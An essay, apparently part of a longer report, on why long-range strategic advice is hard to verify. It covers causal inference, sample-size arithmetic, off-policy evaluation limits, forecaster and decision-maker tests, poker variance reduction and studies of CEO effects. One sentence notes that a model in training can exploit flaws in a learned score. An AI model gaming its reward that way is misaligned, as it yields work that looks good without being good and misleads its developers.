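# Evaluating long-range strategic advice: what single outcomes, track records, simulations and wargames can show

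## Why the quality of a strategic decision is hard to see

Strategic advice is a recommendation about which course of action to take when the main effects will appear over years and depend on what other people do. Consultants give it to company boards, officials give it to heads of government, and people now ask AI systems for it. Such advice is hard to check because nobody can see what would have happened under the rejected option.

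A firm that makes kitchen appliances has to decide whether to enter the market of a neighbouring country. Entry means paying for a factory and a sales network, and it pays off only if demand grows and the established firms don't start a price war. The chance of this good luck is seven in ten. The table gives the firm's profit over the next ten years, in millions of dollars, for each combination of choice and luck. All the figures are invented.

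| | Good luck: demand grows (7 in 10) | Bad luck: price war (3 in 10) | Average over luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | +100 | −60 | +52 |
| Stay out | +20 | +10 | +17 |
| Effect of entering | +80 | −70 | +35 |

Entering is the better choice, by 35 million on average. But three times in ten there is a price war, and the firm loses 60 million while a similar firm that did not enter makes 10 million. Anyone comparing the two results would wrongly credit the second firm with the better strategist.

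Statisticians call the entries in such a table potential outcomes. In *Problem of causal inference*, van Buuren gives the example of a patient named Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment. She would have lived only one more year after the new surgery, but nobody learns this. At least half of the information needed to work out the effect on any single patient is missing. The appliance firm is missing more, because it sees only one of its four cells.

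Four separate difficulties are at work here, and solving one of them would leave the others standing.

A firm cannot observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If it enters and meets a price war, it sees the −60 but not the +10 it would have had by staying out.

**Luck.** Suppose the firm could fill in the missing cell and learned that, in this price war, entering cost it 70 million compared with staying out. That would not make the advice bad, because the adviser had to give it before anyone knew about the price war. The right-hand column measures the quality of the advice by averaging over possible outcomes, most of which never happen. A real firm also doesn't know the odds at the top of the table. It has only someone's estimate of them, and one price war is compatible with a 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of growth.

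**Delay.** Ten years after a strategic decision, the chief executive who made it has probably left, and many later decisions have shaped the result. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* reviews work by Levinthal and March, which found that learning from feedback is myopic, in that results close in time and place are likely to be the most salient. A new factory's cost appears in the first year's accounts, but the customers it wins may not appear until the eighth, so a firm learning this way would learn to avoid building factories.

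Strategic decisions are hard to judge partly because few of them are comparable. A poker player who loses with good cards can play thousands more hands, over which the luck averages out, but a firm may enter only five foreign markets in a generation, each with different rivals and customers. The closer two advisers are in skill, the more decisions it takes to tell them apart.

### The fundamental problem of causal inference

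The missing counterfactual has a standard name, which comes from the statistician Paul Holland. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from a "unit" *u*, which can be a person, a plot of land or a firm, and two things that could happen to it, a treatment *t* and a control *c*. If the unit gets the treatment, the result is Y<sub>t</sub>(u). If it gets the control, the result is Y<sub>c</sub>(u). The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

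Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

The fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe the same unit's outcome under both of two alternatives, and so nobody can observe the effect of choosing one over the other. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Researchers can observe her score at the end of the year, but not the score she would have had after a year of the ordinary programme. Even flicking a light switch on and off shows the switch's effect only on the assumption that the room a second later is the same in every way that matters. If the light had been flickering on its own beforehand, the experiment would prove much less.

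Holland described two ways to learn about causes despite this problem, each of which depends on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

What he called the scientific solution assumes either that the same unit responds in the same way at different times and is unaffected by the earlier trial, or that two different units are alike enough to stand in for each other. These assumptions often hold for laboratory equipment but not for markets. A firm that enters a country, withdraws and tries again faces rivals who remember the first attempt, and no second country matches the first closely enough to serve as its control.

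The statistical solution gives up on the single case and estimates an average over many units, T = E(Y<sub>t</sub>) − E(Y<sub>c</sub>), where E stands for the average over the whole population. If chance decides who gets the treatment, the two groups are comparable, and the difference between their observed averages estimates T. Without random assignment something else gets in. When the effect is the same for every unit, Holland shows that the observed gap equals

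T + [ E(Y<sub>c</sub> | treated) − E(Y<sub>c</sub> | untreated) ]

The bracketed term is the gap the two groups would have shown even if nobody had received the treatment. Firms that go abroad may well have spare cash and a good product, and so would have earned more than the others at home too. If a survey found that entrants earn more, the difference would combine the effect of entering with any advantages those firms already had.

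Random assignment removes the bracketed term, but effects can still vary a great deal from unit to unit. Holland warns that for anyone who cares about one particular unit, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". A board deciding about one country in one year is in that position.

### Where results can be checked

Chess players mostly avoid these problems. The rules determine who won, usually on the same day, and two players can return to the same position and try another move as often as they like. A programmer can run code against a set of tests. A mathematician can write a proof in the formal language Lean, whose kernel (a small program at its core) checks every step, so a stranger who doesn't understand the theorem can still rely on the result. All three have a verifier, a procedure for distinguishing good output from bad without trusting whoever produced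 it.

Checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a while to fill in and moments to check. Other proposals are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Strategic advice is similar. An adviser can quickly tell the appliance firm to enter the market, but the first real evidence about that advice comes a decade later and fills only one cell of the table.

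### When people become experts

People do become experts at things that no program can check. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when this happens. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in moments without comparing options. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

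Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, identify two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning that cues a person could pick up have stable relationships to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. People who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not meet both conditions. For political forecasting, Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

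An uncertain field can still offer valid cues for judgment. Kahneman and Klein class both poker and warfare as environments with high validity and a lot of chance, where the best moves reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee success. But generals fight only a few campaigns, while poker players play thousands of hands, so commanders may get too little practice at their longest decisions even if warfare provides valid cues. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts have a related problem. They get ample feedback on short-term calls, which builds their confidence, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

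In *Strategic decisions: When can you trust your gut?* (2010), McKinsey asked Kahneman and Klein whether market entry, mergers and research investments count as high-validity environments. Klein answered that none of them really do, though he thought they had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier. He said that executives can miss whole parts of the problem, such as what a competitor is about to do, and that some earn a reputation for great successes by taking chances that reasonable people would refuse. These are the opinions of two psychologists, not measurements of executives' decisions, but their reasoning is hard to dispute because results that take ten years to arrive cannot provide rapid feedback.

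Simple formulas have outperformed human experts in some fields. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared the two. Formulas did better in 63 studies, experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas do well with weak cues because they apply them consistently. But researchers could make these comparisons only because each case ended in something they could count, such as a diagnosis or a job that someone left. Building such a formula requires, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that stay stable long enough for the formula to remain valid. Market entry decisions largely lack all three.

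### What a claim of superhuman skill would have to show

Superhuman strategic competence means giving advice that leads to better expected results than the best human strategists would get with the same information and resources. "Expected" refers to the right-hand column of the table, so a single success is weak evidence of superhuman competence. The information and resources must be the same because an adviser who wins by having better market data has only shown that the data is valuable.

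Certifying an adviser means giving outsiders enough evidence to rely on advice they cannot check. A claim that an adviser is merely useful needs fairly little evidence, because the client can do much of the checking. If an AI system points out a tariff that the board had forgotten, the board can look it up. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar case, a puzzle that asks for a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find the answer, but everyone recognises "sky" once they hear it. Even in chess, weaker grandmasters could see that Kasparov's idea was right when someone led them through it.

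A system with superhuman strategic skill would sometimes be right when the best human judges disagree with it. Suppose it recommends staying out of a market that the industry's most respected strategist would enter. She cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it reflects a deeper insight or an ordinary mistake. She can ask for the reasoning, but a convincing argument for staying out does not show that entry would have lost money.

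Klein's tradition usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues and treats the best practitioners as the standard, so it can rank people within a profession but can't measure skill beyond the profession's best. Kahneman's tradition compares experts with a formula on actual outcomes. This can show that even the best practitioner is beatable, but a claim of superhuman strategic skill would then need many clear, comparable outcomes, which strategy rarely produces. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists strategy with science, law and medicine as fields where people can no longer reliably grade superhuman work. The paper asserts this without experimental evidence, but it follows from the judges being less skilled than the system they are grading. It also leaves open whether long-range strategy has room for superhuman skill at all, which is disputed.

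### Why the missing verifier also matters in training

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training shifts it towards the attempts that score well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, distinguishes scores that a program computes, such as whether tests pass, from scores assigned by a second model that has learned from human preferences. It recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible, because a model in training can exploit flaws in a learned score.

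AI systems can become extremely good at a task when a perfect verifier checks their results. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, reached superhuman play without human games to learn from, judged only by the rules of the game. In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy observed that language models were advancing quickly on checkable work such as mathematics and code, possibly past the top experts, while strategic tasks were among those that lagged. In his account, a system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each. A ten-year market entry allows none of these, so skill at it would have to come from imitating people or generalising from other training. Karpathy treats such generalisation as something one can only hope for, but his argument doesn't show that it must fail.

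Long tasks are difficult to train AI models on even when they are simpler than strategy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reports that sparse and hard-to-verify rewards make training on long tasks stall or collapse. One remedy is to build each task backwards from a known answer. *Tev* (2026) starts with a small invented world whose correct state is known, turns it into a set of files, and corrupts the files in controlled ways, so that a model's progress in repairing them can be scored exactly. Training on 1,170 of these environments improved two open models, and the gains carried over to other tasks of different lengths. Writing a market-entry exercise this way would require knowing beforehand whether the firm should enter.

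## How much evidence separates skill from luck

Suppose an evaluator could mark every piece of strategic advice right or wrong, which is a generous assumption. How many decisions would it take to tell an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time from one who guesses between two options and is right half the time?

### The number of decisions

The evaluator needs a pass mark that guessers seldom reach but skilled advisers usually do. Under a common convention, at most 5 percent of guessers and at least 80 percent of skilled advisers should pass. The 80 percent is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size.

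Someone who guesses on 153 decisions, with an even chance of being right on each, gets 76 or 77 right on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 6. Only one guesser in twenty scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the pass mark is 87. An adviser with a true hit rate of 60 percent averages 92 and passes about four times in five. With only 50 decisions, a pass mark set the same way would fail about two in three such advisers.

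The general formula for the number of decisions is

n = [ z<sub>α</sub> √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + z<sub>β</sub> √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) ]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

where p<sub>0</sub> is the guesser's hit rate, p<sub>1</sub> is the skilled adviser's, and z<sub>α</sub> = 1.645 and z<sub>β</sub> = 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that go with 5 percent and 80 percent. For a 60 percent adviser this comes to (0.822 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 150. The gap between the two hit rates enters as a square, so halving the adviser's edge roughly quadruples the number of decisions.

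| True hit rate | Decisions needed | Starting year for an answer in 2026, at one major decision a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1409 |
| 60% | 153 | 1873 |
| 70% | 37 | 1989 |
| 80% | 15 | 2011 |

The formula is an approximation, and its figures in the bottom row are a few decisions too low. The dates also leave out the decade or so that a strategic decision takes to show its results. Still, an adviser who was right on 80% of hard calls would stand out within one career.

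Showing that an AI system beats the best human strategists takes more evidence than showing that it beats a coin flip. If the best human is right 60 percent of the time and the system 65 percent, the matching formula for two separate records gives about 1,160 decisions each. Giving both the same decisions reduces the number needed, because decisions on which they agree favour neither. If they disagree on 15 percent of decisions and the system is right in two-thirds of those, about 54 disagreements are enough, which would take about 360 decisions to collect. But when they disagree, the firm can follow only one of them, so nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

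An AI system has an advantage because it could advise thousands of firms in the same year, but this helps only to the extent that the firms' luck is independent. If the results of any two decisions made in one year have a correlation of ρ, then m decisions count as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because one recession hits every firm, ten thousand firms count as about 20 independent decisions. A system with a 60 percent hit rate would then need about eight years of advice, plus the wait for results, instead of 153 years. This estimate depends on a correlation that nobody knows in advance.

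### Picking the winner afterwards

These numbers apply when the evaluator chose the adviser before looking at the record. Clients usually hear of an adviser because the record is good, so judging that adviser as if chosen at random ignores a selection effect.

If 1,000 advisers each guess on ten calls with even odds, each has a 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right. On average, about one of them will have a perfect record, and the chance that at least one does is 62 percent. A client who meets an adviser with a perfect record may reason that a guesser would do this only about once in a thousand times. That probability applies to an adviser chosen before the calls were made, not to one picked afterward as the best of the thousand.

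A perfect record is weak evidence of skill even when a few advisers are skilled. Suppose ten of a thousand advisers are right 60 percent of the time and the other 990 guess at even odds. Over ten calls, each skilled adviser has a 0.6 percent chance of a perfect record, so the skilled group produces 0.06 perfect records on average and the guessers produce 0.97. An adviser with a perfect record therefore has about a 6 percent chance of being skilled.

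An evaluator can raise the pass mark to allow for the size of the field. To keep the chance that any of a thousand guessers passes at 5 percent, each guesser's chance of passing has to be 1 in 20,000. This raises the number of decisions needed to recognise an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time from 153 to about 560. Alternatively, the evaluator can pick the adviser with the best record and count only that adviser's later calls. A guesser who got ten calls right has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right too, but ten more strategic calls may take ten years.

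An outsider cannot make either correction without knowing how many candidates there were. A developer who tries fifty versions of an AI system and publishes only the best one's record has selected that version just as the client selected the adviser. The celebrated chief executives and generals in the next two sections were also selected this way.

### Learning from decisions that somebody else made

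Testing a new adviser on the many thousands of past decisions held in archives would save a great deal of time, but other people made those decisions. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would have done, using records made under another rule. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes its two main methods and proposes a way to combine them.

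Importance sampling estimates how advice would have performed by reweighting records of past decisions. Suppose 1,000 firms each tossed a coin to decide whether to enter a foreign market, and an adviser would have told all of them to enter. Each firm's weight is the probability of its choice under the adviser's rule divided by the probability under the coin toss, so a firm that entered gets 1 / 0.5 = 2 and a firm that stayed out gets 0. The average of the weighted profits over all 1,000 firms estimates the average profit if every firm had entered. The method requires no theory of how markets work, and its errors average out to zero.

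Strategy usually involves a series of choices, and the weights for those choices multiply. If a firm chose by coin toss at ten successive steps, its trajectory (the sequence of events that followed) has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the adviser's ten-step plan. A matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,024 and all others get 0. An archive of 1,000 such trajectories would therefore contain about one that matches the plan, and collecting 150 matches would take an archive of more than 150,000.

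Past managers may agree with an adviser's plan more often than coin tosses would. If they agreed 90 percent of the time at each of ten steps, 35 percent of past trajectories would match the whole plan. But there is little to learn from testing a plan so close to existing practice, and a superhuman adviser is interesting because of the choices that ordinary managers would not make. If nobody ever took the recommended option, weighting past trajectories can't evaluate it, however much data there is. The weights also depend on the probability of each past choice, and board minutes don't record that the directors had a 30 percent chance of voting the other way.

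The other method is to fit a model to the records and run the adviser's plan through the model. This gives steady answers, but the model may be wrong in ways that the data can't reveal. Jiang and Li's "doubly robust" estimator starts from the model's prediction and then adds an importance-weighted correction for the amount by which the model missed. For a single decision it is

V̂(s) + ρ ( r − R̂(s, a) )

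where V̂(s) is the model's estimate for the adviser's rule in situation s, r is the observed result, R̂(s, a) is the result that the model predicted for the action taken, and ρ is the weight. The estimate stays correct on average even with a bad model, and a good model makes it much less noisy. It usually had the smallest error in their tests, which included a simulated car on a hill, a sailing problem and a simulator built from a charity's donation records. Those tests relied on thousands of simulated trajectories.

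Jiang and Li also proved a limit on what any method can do. For a plan with H steps, the variance of any unbiased estimate, per trajectory, is at least

Σ E[ ρ²<sub>1:t−1</sub> · Var<sub>t</sub>(V(s<sub>t</sub>)) ], summed over t = 1 to H + 1

Here ρ<sub>1:t−1</sub> is the product of the weights up to step t − 1, and the variance term measures the luck that enters at step t. In the coin-tossing example the squared weight averages 2 per step, so the variance from luck after the tenth decision is multiplied by 1,024 in the sum. The proof assumes that each distinct past counts as a different situation, that choices and observations come from finite lists, and that the payoff arrives only at the end. Unfortunately, these assumptions fit strategy well. The problem gets easier if different paths can lead to the same situation. An evaluator who assumes that a firm's position depends on only a few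 numbers could therefore learn from far more of the archive, but the conclusions would depend on how accurate that assumption is.

Later work has looked for assumptions that remove the exponential growth, but some natural ones are too weak. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) assumes that long-run value is a weighted sum of known features and that the records cover all the features well. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression works for a single decision, but for a long series of decisions no estimator avoids needing a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

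The favourable results need stronger assumptions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) requires complete trajectories, good coverage, and a value function that is linear for every possible policy. If only the adviser's own policy has this last property, an exponential bound still applies. Its successor, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025), includes a guarantee for finding a near-optimal policy with a number of trajectories that grows with C³H⁷d³/ε². Here H is the number of steps, d is the number of features, ε is the error allowed, and C measures how badly the records can under-represent the situations that some policy would reach. At ten steps H⁷ is ten million, although the formula gives an upper limit and the true requirement may be lower. If every coin-tossing trajectory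 counts as its own situation, C is at least 1,024 at ten steps, so the limit still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a lower bound on the data needed to learn a good strategy from past decisions. The bound grows with the smallest of three quantities, which include 2<sup>H</sup>, where H is the number of decisions in a sequence, and the square root of the number of possible situations. Long sequences therefore increase the data needed most where situations rarely recur. A warehouse that restocks the same shelves every week may avoid this problem, but a country deciding whether to join an alliance probably won't.

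### Testing forecasters

Economists have studied the related question of whether a test of stated probabilities can tell an expert who knows the true probabilities of events from a charlatan who knows nothing. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a wide class of such tests can't, and his work with Wojciech Olszewski extended the result.

Suppose a test reaches its verdict in a finite time and almost always passes an expert who reports the truth. The test can be treated as a game in which nature picks the true probabilities and the expert picks a forecast, trying to pass. An expert who moved second, knowing nature's pick, could report it and almost always pass. By the minimax theorem, moving second brings no advantage if the players can randomise. So some way of choosing forecasts at random almost always passes, whatever nature does, and a charlatan can use it.

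Comparing two forecasters is easier than certifying the skill of one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) and Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) found tests that identify the better informed of two forecasters, and tests of this kind typically reward honest forecasts. Other researchers avoided the original impossibility result by requiring less of the test or by assuming more about how the events arise.

### Testing a decision-maker against an adviser

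Governments and boards mostly act without publishing probabilities. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outsider can tell who knows more from their actions alone. The main example is a government, whose decisions have visible consequences, and an opposition, whose proposals are never tried.

In each period the adviser recommends one of n options and the decision-maker picks one. The outsider sees both choices but only the payoff of the option the decision-maker picked, a number between 1 and some maximum K. One of the two people knows everything the other knows and something more, and this extra knowledge would raise her expected payoff by at least a fixed amount in every period. The outsider doesn't know which of them it is or what kind of information they have. This is an easy case for the outsider, because real rivals usually each know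 something the other has missed, so a test that fails here also fails as a general method for ranking strategists.

Babichenko concentrates on scoring tests, which assign a number to each combination of choice, advice and payoff and average the numbers over time. The test selects the decision-maker if the average is positive and the adviser if it is negative. If the average is zero, it selects whichever of them was named beforehand. Both people care only about being selected, which is a deliberately extreme assumption. The test succeeds if the better-informed person can guarantee being selected in the long run.

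If the decision-maker and the adviser choose at the same moment, a successful scoring test exists for any number of options n. The score is the payoff u when their choices match and −u/(n − 1) when they differ, and ties go to the decision-maker. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match, with the payoff setting the stakes.

Suppose one option pays 3 and the other pays 1, and which is which is random each period. If only the adviser knows which is better, the decision-maker can do no better than pick at random, and the adviser names the worse option every time. Half the time the decision-maker takes the better option, so they differ and the score is −3. The other half they match on the worse option and the score is +1. The average is −1, and the test correctly selects the adviser. If only the decision-maker knows, she takes the better option one time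 in four. Her average score is then zero whatever the adviser names, and a tie selects her. The test is right in both cases, but it leads an informed adviser to recommend the worse option and an informed decision-maker to take it three times in four.

Babichenko also gives a version with a time limit, which selects the decision-maker if the total score after T periods is at least −T<sup>3/4</sup>. The chance of a wrong verdict shrinks quickly as T grows, but the proof requires T to be at least 16/δ⁴, where δ is the margin per period by which a better-informed adviser wins. For a margin of 0.1, that is 160,000 periods, though a sharper proof might lower the figure.

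When there are two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed person and secure more than half of the welfare that the decision-maker could have achieved, which is the same share that choosing by coin toss secures.

The proof uses a safe option that yields k, where k is large, and a risky one that yields k³ with probability p and 1 otherwise. Under any successful scoring test, the decision-maker takes the risky option with probability 1/(1 + L), where L is a non-negative linear function of p. At p = 1/k the risky option is worth about k², far more than k. To get more than half of that, she must take it more than half the time, so L must be below 1 there. Since L is linear and can't be negative at p = 1, it can't be much above 1 at p = 0. She therefore takes the risky option at least about half the time at p = 0, even though it always yields 1 there and the safe option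 yields k.

No scoring test works if one person chooses after seeing the other's choice, even with two options and conditions that never change. This is true whoever goes first. People usually choose in sequence, since an opposition reacts to what the government has announced and consultants report before the board votes.

Simultaneous choice works because both people have to randomise, and the proportions in which the decision-maker does so reveal her beliefs. If one of them can see the other's move, the score itself has to change sign exactly where one option becomes better than the other. When each option pays either 1 or 2, that point is where the chance that only the first pays 2 equals the chance that only the second does. The score includes the payoff of only one option, and Babichenko shows that no formula based on one payoff can change sign exactly at a boundary that depends on both.

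**A safe and a risky option.** There is an exception when one option has a fixed, known payoff c and the adviser speaks first, as when a board hears a recommendation on each project and then accepts or rejects the project. The score is zero if the board plays safe. If it takes the risk and receives u, the score is u − c if the adviser said no and c − u if the adviser said yes. Ties go to the adviser. A better-informed adviser can avoid losing by giving good advice. A better-informed board can expose bad advice by taking the risk. In Babichenko's proof, the board takes the risk even when the adviser has wrongly recommended a bad project, because the project's failure is the only public evidence against the adviser.

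The exception does not apply if the board acts first. An adviser may know that the board was wrong to turn down a project, but he can't prove it, because nobody will see how the project would have done.

An adviser and a decision-maker can be harder to rank when they choose honestly than when they manoeuvre to do well on the test. Babichenko shows this with an example in which both choose what they believe is best. The safe option yields 2 and the risky one yields 3 or 1, so the risky one is better when the probability of 3 is above one half. The table gives two possible worlds, each with three equally common situations. In world A the adviser knows more, and in world B the decision-maker does.

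| What the outsider sees | World A: decision-maker's and adviser's probability of 3 | World B: decision-maker's and adviser's probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose safe | 2/5 and 0 | 2/5 and 2/5 |
| Decision-maker safe, adviser risky | 2/5 and 4/5 | 2/5 and 3/5 |
| Both choose risky; it pays 3 four times in five | 4/5 and 4/5 | 4/5 and 3/5 |

The outsider's records are identical in the two worlds, however long they run. In the middle row, the decision-maker is wrong to play safe in world A and right in world B, because the worlds differ only in payoffs that never occur. More data of the same kind would therefore not help the outsider tell the worlds apart, whereas it could in principle fix the shortage of decisions described earlier in this section.

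Babichenko also shows that the obstacles disappear if the two people take turns as decision-maker, since the outsider can then compare results directly. They also disappear if both people must forecast the payoff of the option actually taken, because the better-informed person will on average have the smaller squared error. When choices are simultaneous, a more complicated test can also keep most of the welfare by testing only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on and rewarding good decisions in between. If 150 test rounds were enough, the last would fall in period 22,500. But if the decision-maker moves first, no well-behaved test can both identify the better-informed person and get the decision-maker to choose well, because an ignorant adviser can copy what an informed one would have done.

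### How poker programs passed the test

Poker involves a lot of luck, but researchers have shown that programs can beat top professionals. They measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizable.

Early matches between programs and professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em show how much play it takes to separate skill from luck. In 2015 four professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 80,000 hands, a result only on the edge of statistical significance. In January 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per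 hand, with 99.98 percent statistical significance.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to get the same certainty from fewer poker hands by subtracting part of the luck. After each chance event, such as the dealer turning over a card, the method estimates how much better or worse the result was for the player than the average result would have been. It subtracts that amount from the final score, so a lucky card lowers the score and an unlucky one raises it. Because the odds of each card are known, these corrections average out to zero. The adjusted score is therefore right on average even if the estimates are poor, though poor estimates leave more of the luck in.

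AIVAT does the same for a program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, since the program's probabilities are available. It also averages over all the private cards the program might have held, because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever of them it held.

In simulated no-limit poker games, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a hand's result from 26 chips to 8, with a big blind of 2 chips. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it falls about tenfold. By the standard formula for averages, detecting a margin of 0.05 big blinds per hand would take about 417,000 hands using raw chip counts and about 41,000 using AIVAT.

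Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (*DeepStack*, 2017) applied AIVAT to their own program, which played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. By chip count, DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a little over 4 standard deviations from zero. The AIVAT estimate was 486, over 20 standard deviations from zero, so the program had been slightly lucky. Of the 11 players who finished the full 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat 10 by a statistically significant margin. The entrants had described themselves as professionals and two-thirds of them didn't finish, so this is weaker evidence of superhuman skill than Libratus's win over four leading specialists. But with AIVAT, 3,000 hands were enough to give a useful answer about a single opponent.

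A later program, Pluribus, lost chips overall against groups of five professionals, but AIVAT still showed that it was the stronger player. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that result but show how easily someone could abuse AIVAT. They fitted its estimates of value to the 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment after seeing the data. In one run, every player appeared to win by more than 2,000 thousandths per hand, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. Other runs appeared to show, with very high statistical significance, that each player had won and also that each had lost. An evaluator therefore has to fix the estimates before the match. Kim and Sandholm also cut the number of hands needed by up to 43 percent by giving less weight to hands whose estimates are uncertain, at the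 risk of some bias.

An evaluator could apply this correction to the appliance firm from the first section. Entering the market has a 70% chance of good luck, worth +100, and a 30% chance of a price war, worth −60, so the average is 52. If the firm enters and meets the price war, its position falls from 52 to −60. The correction is therefore +112, which removes the effect of the bad luck and gives an adjusted result of −60 + 112 = 52.

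If the evaluator misjudges the two outcomes as 80 and 0, the average before luck acts is 56. The adjusted result is then 76 after good luck and −4 after a price war, which still average 52. But if the evaluator instead gets the outcomes right and thinks a price war is as likely as not, every adjusted result is 20. More data from the same market would reveal this mistake only if the evaluator went back to counting how often price wars happen, and a firm sees few of them.

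Poker players can calculate the odds from the deck, but the odds of price wars, coups or changes in technology can't be calculated that way. Each strategic decision also changes the position from which the next one starts, while each poker hand starts afresh. Business rivals often learn something of a firm's plans and respond to them, whereas a poker opponent can't react to cards he hasn't seen.

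Evaluations of strategic advice can meet some of the other requirements, and one of these is easier to meet with an AI system than with a person. An evaluator can give the system the same brief a thousand times and record how often it recommends each option, which isn't practical with a human adviser. Evaluators can also write down their estimates of value before the results come in. But if the odds and values are both exactly right, the appliance firm's adjusted result is 52 whether the firm is lucky or unlucky, and an evaluator who knew those odds and values could have judged the advice on the day the adviser gave it.

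## The records of companies and chief executives

Listed companies publish accounts every year, and anyone can look up who was running each company at the time. These accounts are the largest archive of strategic results, with tens of thousands of firm-years (one firm's results in one year) that researchers can search for evidence of skill. They usually measure performance by return on assets, a year's profit as a percentage of the value of everything the firm owns.

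### The chief-executive effect

Variance decomposition divides the variation in return on assets among the calendar year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. Quigley and Graffin (2016) explain the usual procedure in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. A researcher first predicts each firm-year's return from the calendar year alone and calculates the R-squared, the share of the total variance that the predictions account for. She then adds the industry, the firm and the chief executive in turn, and credits each with the resulting increase in R-squared. After the last step, the prediction for a firm-year is roughly the average return over that chief executive's tenure, adjusted for the state of the economy.

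In a 2007 study that Quigley and Graffin treat as typical, the year accounted for 3.6 percent of the variance, the industry for 11.8, the firm for 19.1 and the chief executive for 13.4, which left 52.1 percent unexplained. Most estimates of the chief-executive effect are near 15 percent. A large effect means that returns under many chief executives were well above or well below what the year, industry and firm would predict, not that chief executives are good at their jobs. The estimate also depends on the order in which researchers enter the categories, because the categories overlap. When Quigley and Graffin entered the chief executive first instead of last, the effect rose from 18.0 to 52.8 percent.

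Part of the apparent effect of chief executives is noise. If chief executives made no difference and each year's return were a random draw with a standard deviation of 13.7 points, the figure across all firm-years in Quigley and Graffin's data, four-year averages would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. The procedure would attribute that variation to the chief executives. The management researcher Markus Fitza told Carrier Management (2015) that the average tenure is about four years, which he thought might be too short for luck to even out.

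Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tried to measure how much of the apparent chief-executive effect could be chance. He kept the real firms, industries, years and tenures but replaced every return with a random number, so that the true effect was zero. The procedure still attributed an average of 13.3 percent of the variance to chief executives over 100 trials, compared with 17.7 percent for the real returns. Subtracting 13.8, the upper end of the confidence interval for the random data, left 3.9 percent. Fitza concluded that the part of the effect clearly distinguishable from chance is between 3.9 and 5.0 percent of the variance.

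The size of the false effect can be calculated from the number of categories in the prediction. In pure noise, each added category explains on average 1/(N − 1) of the variance, where N is the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin rebuilt Fitza's sample with 20,348 firm-years, 1,399 firms and 3,627 chief executives, leaving out chief executives who served a single year. Adding chief executives to a prediction that already included firms therefore added 2,228 categories, which would explain on average 2,228 / 20,347, or 11.0 percent, of the variance in pure noise, and their random data gave the same figure.

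Quigley and Graffin replied with two other measures. Adjusted R-squared penalizes each added category, so useless categories add nothing on average. A multilevel model treats the chief executives' effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution after allowing for the scatter that yearly noise alone would produce in each chief executive's average.

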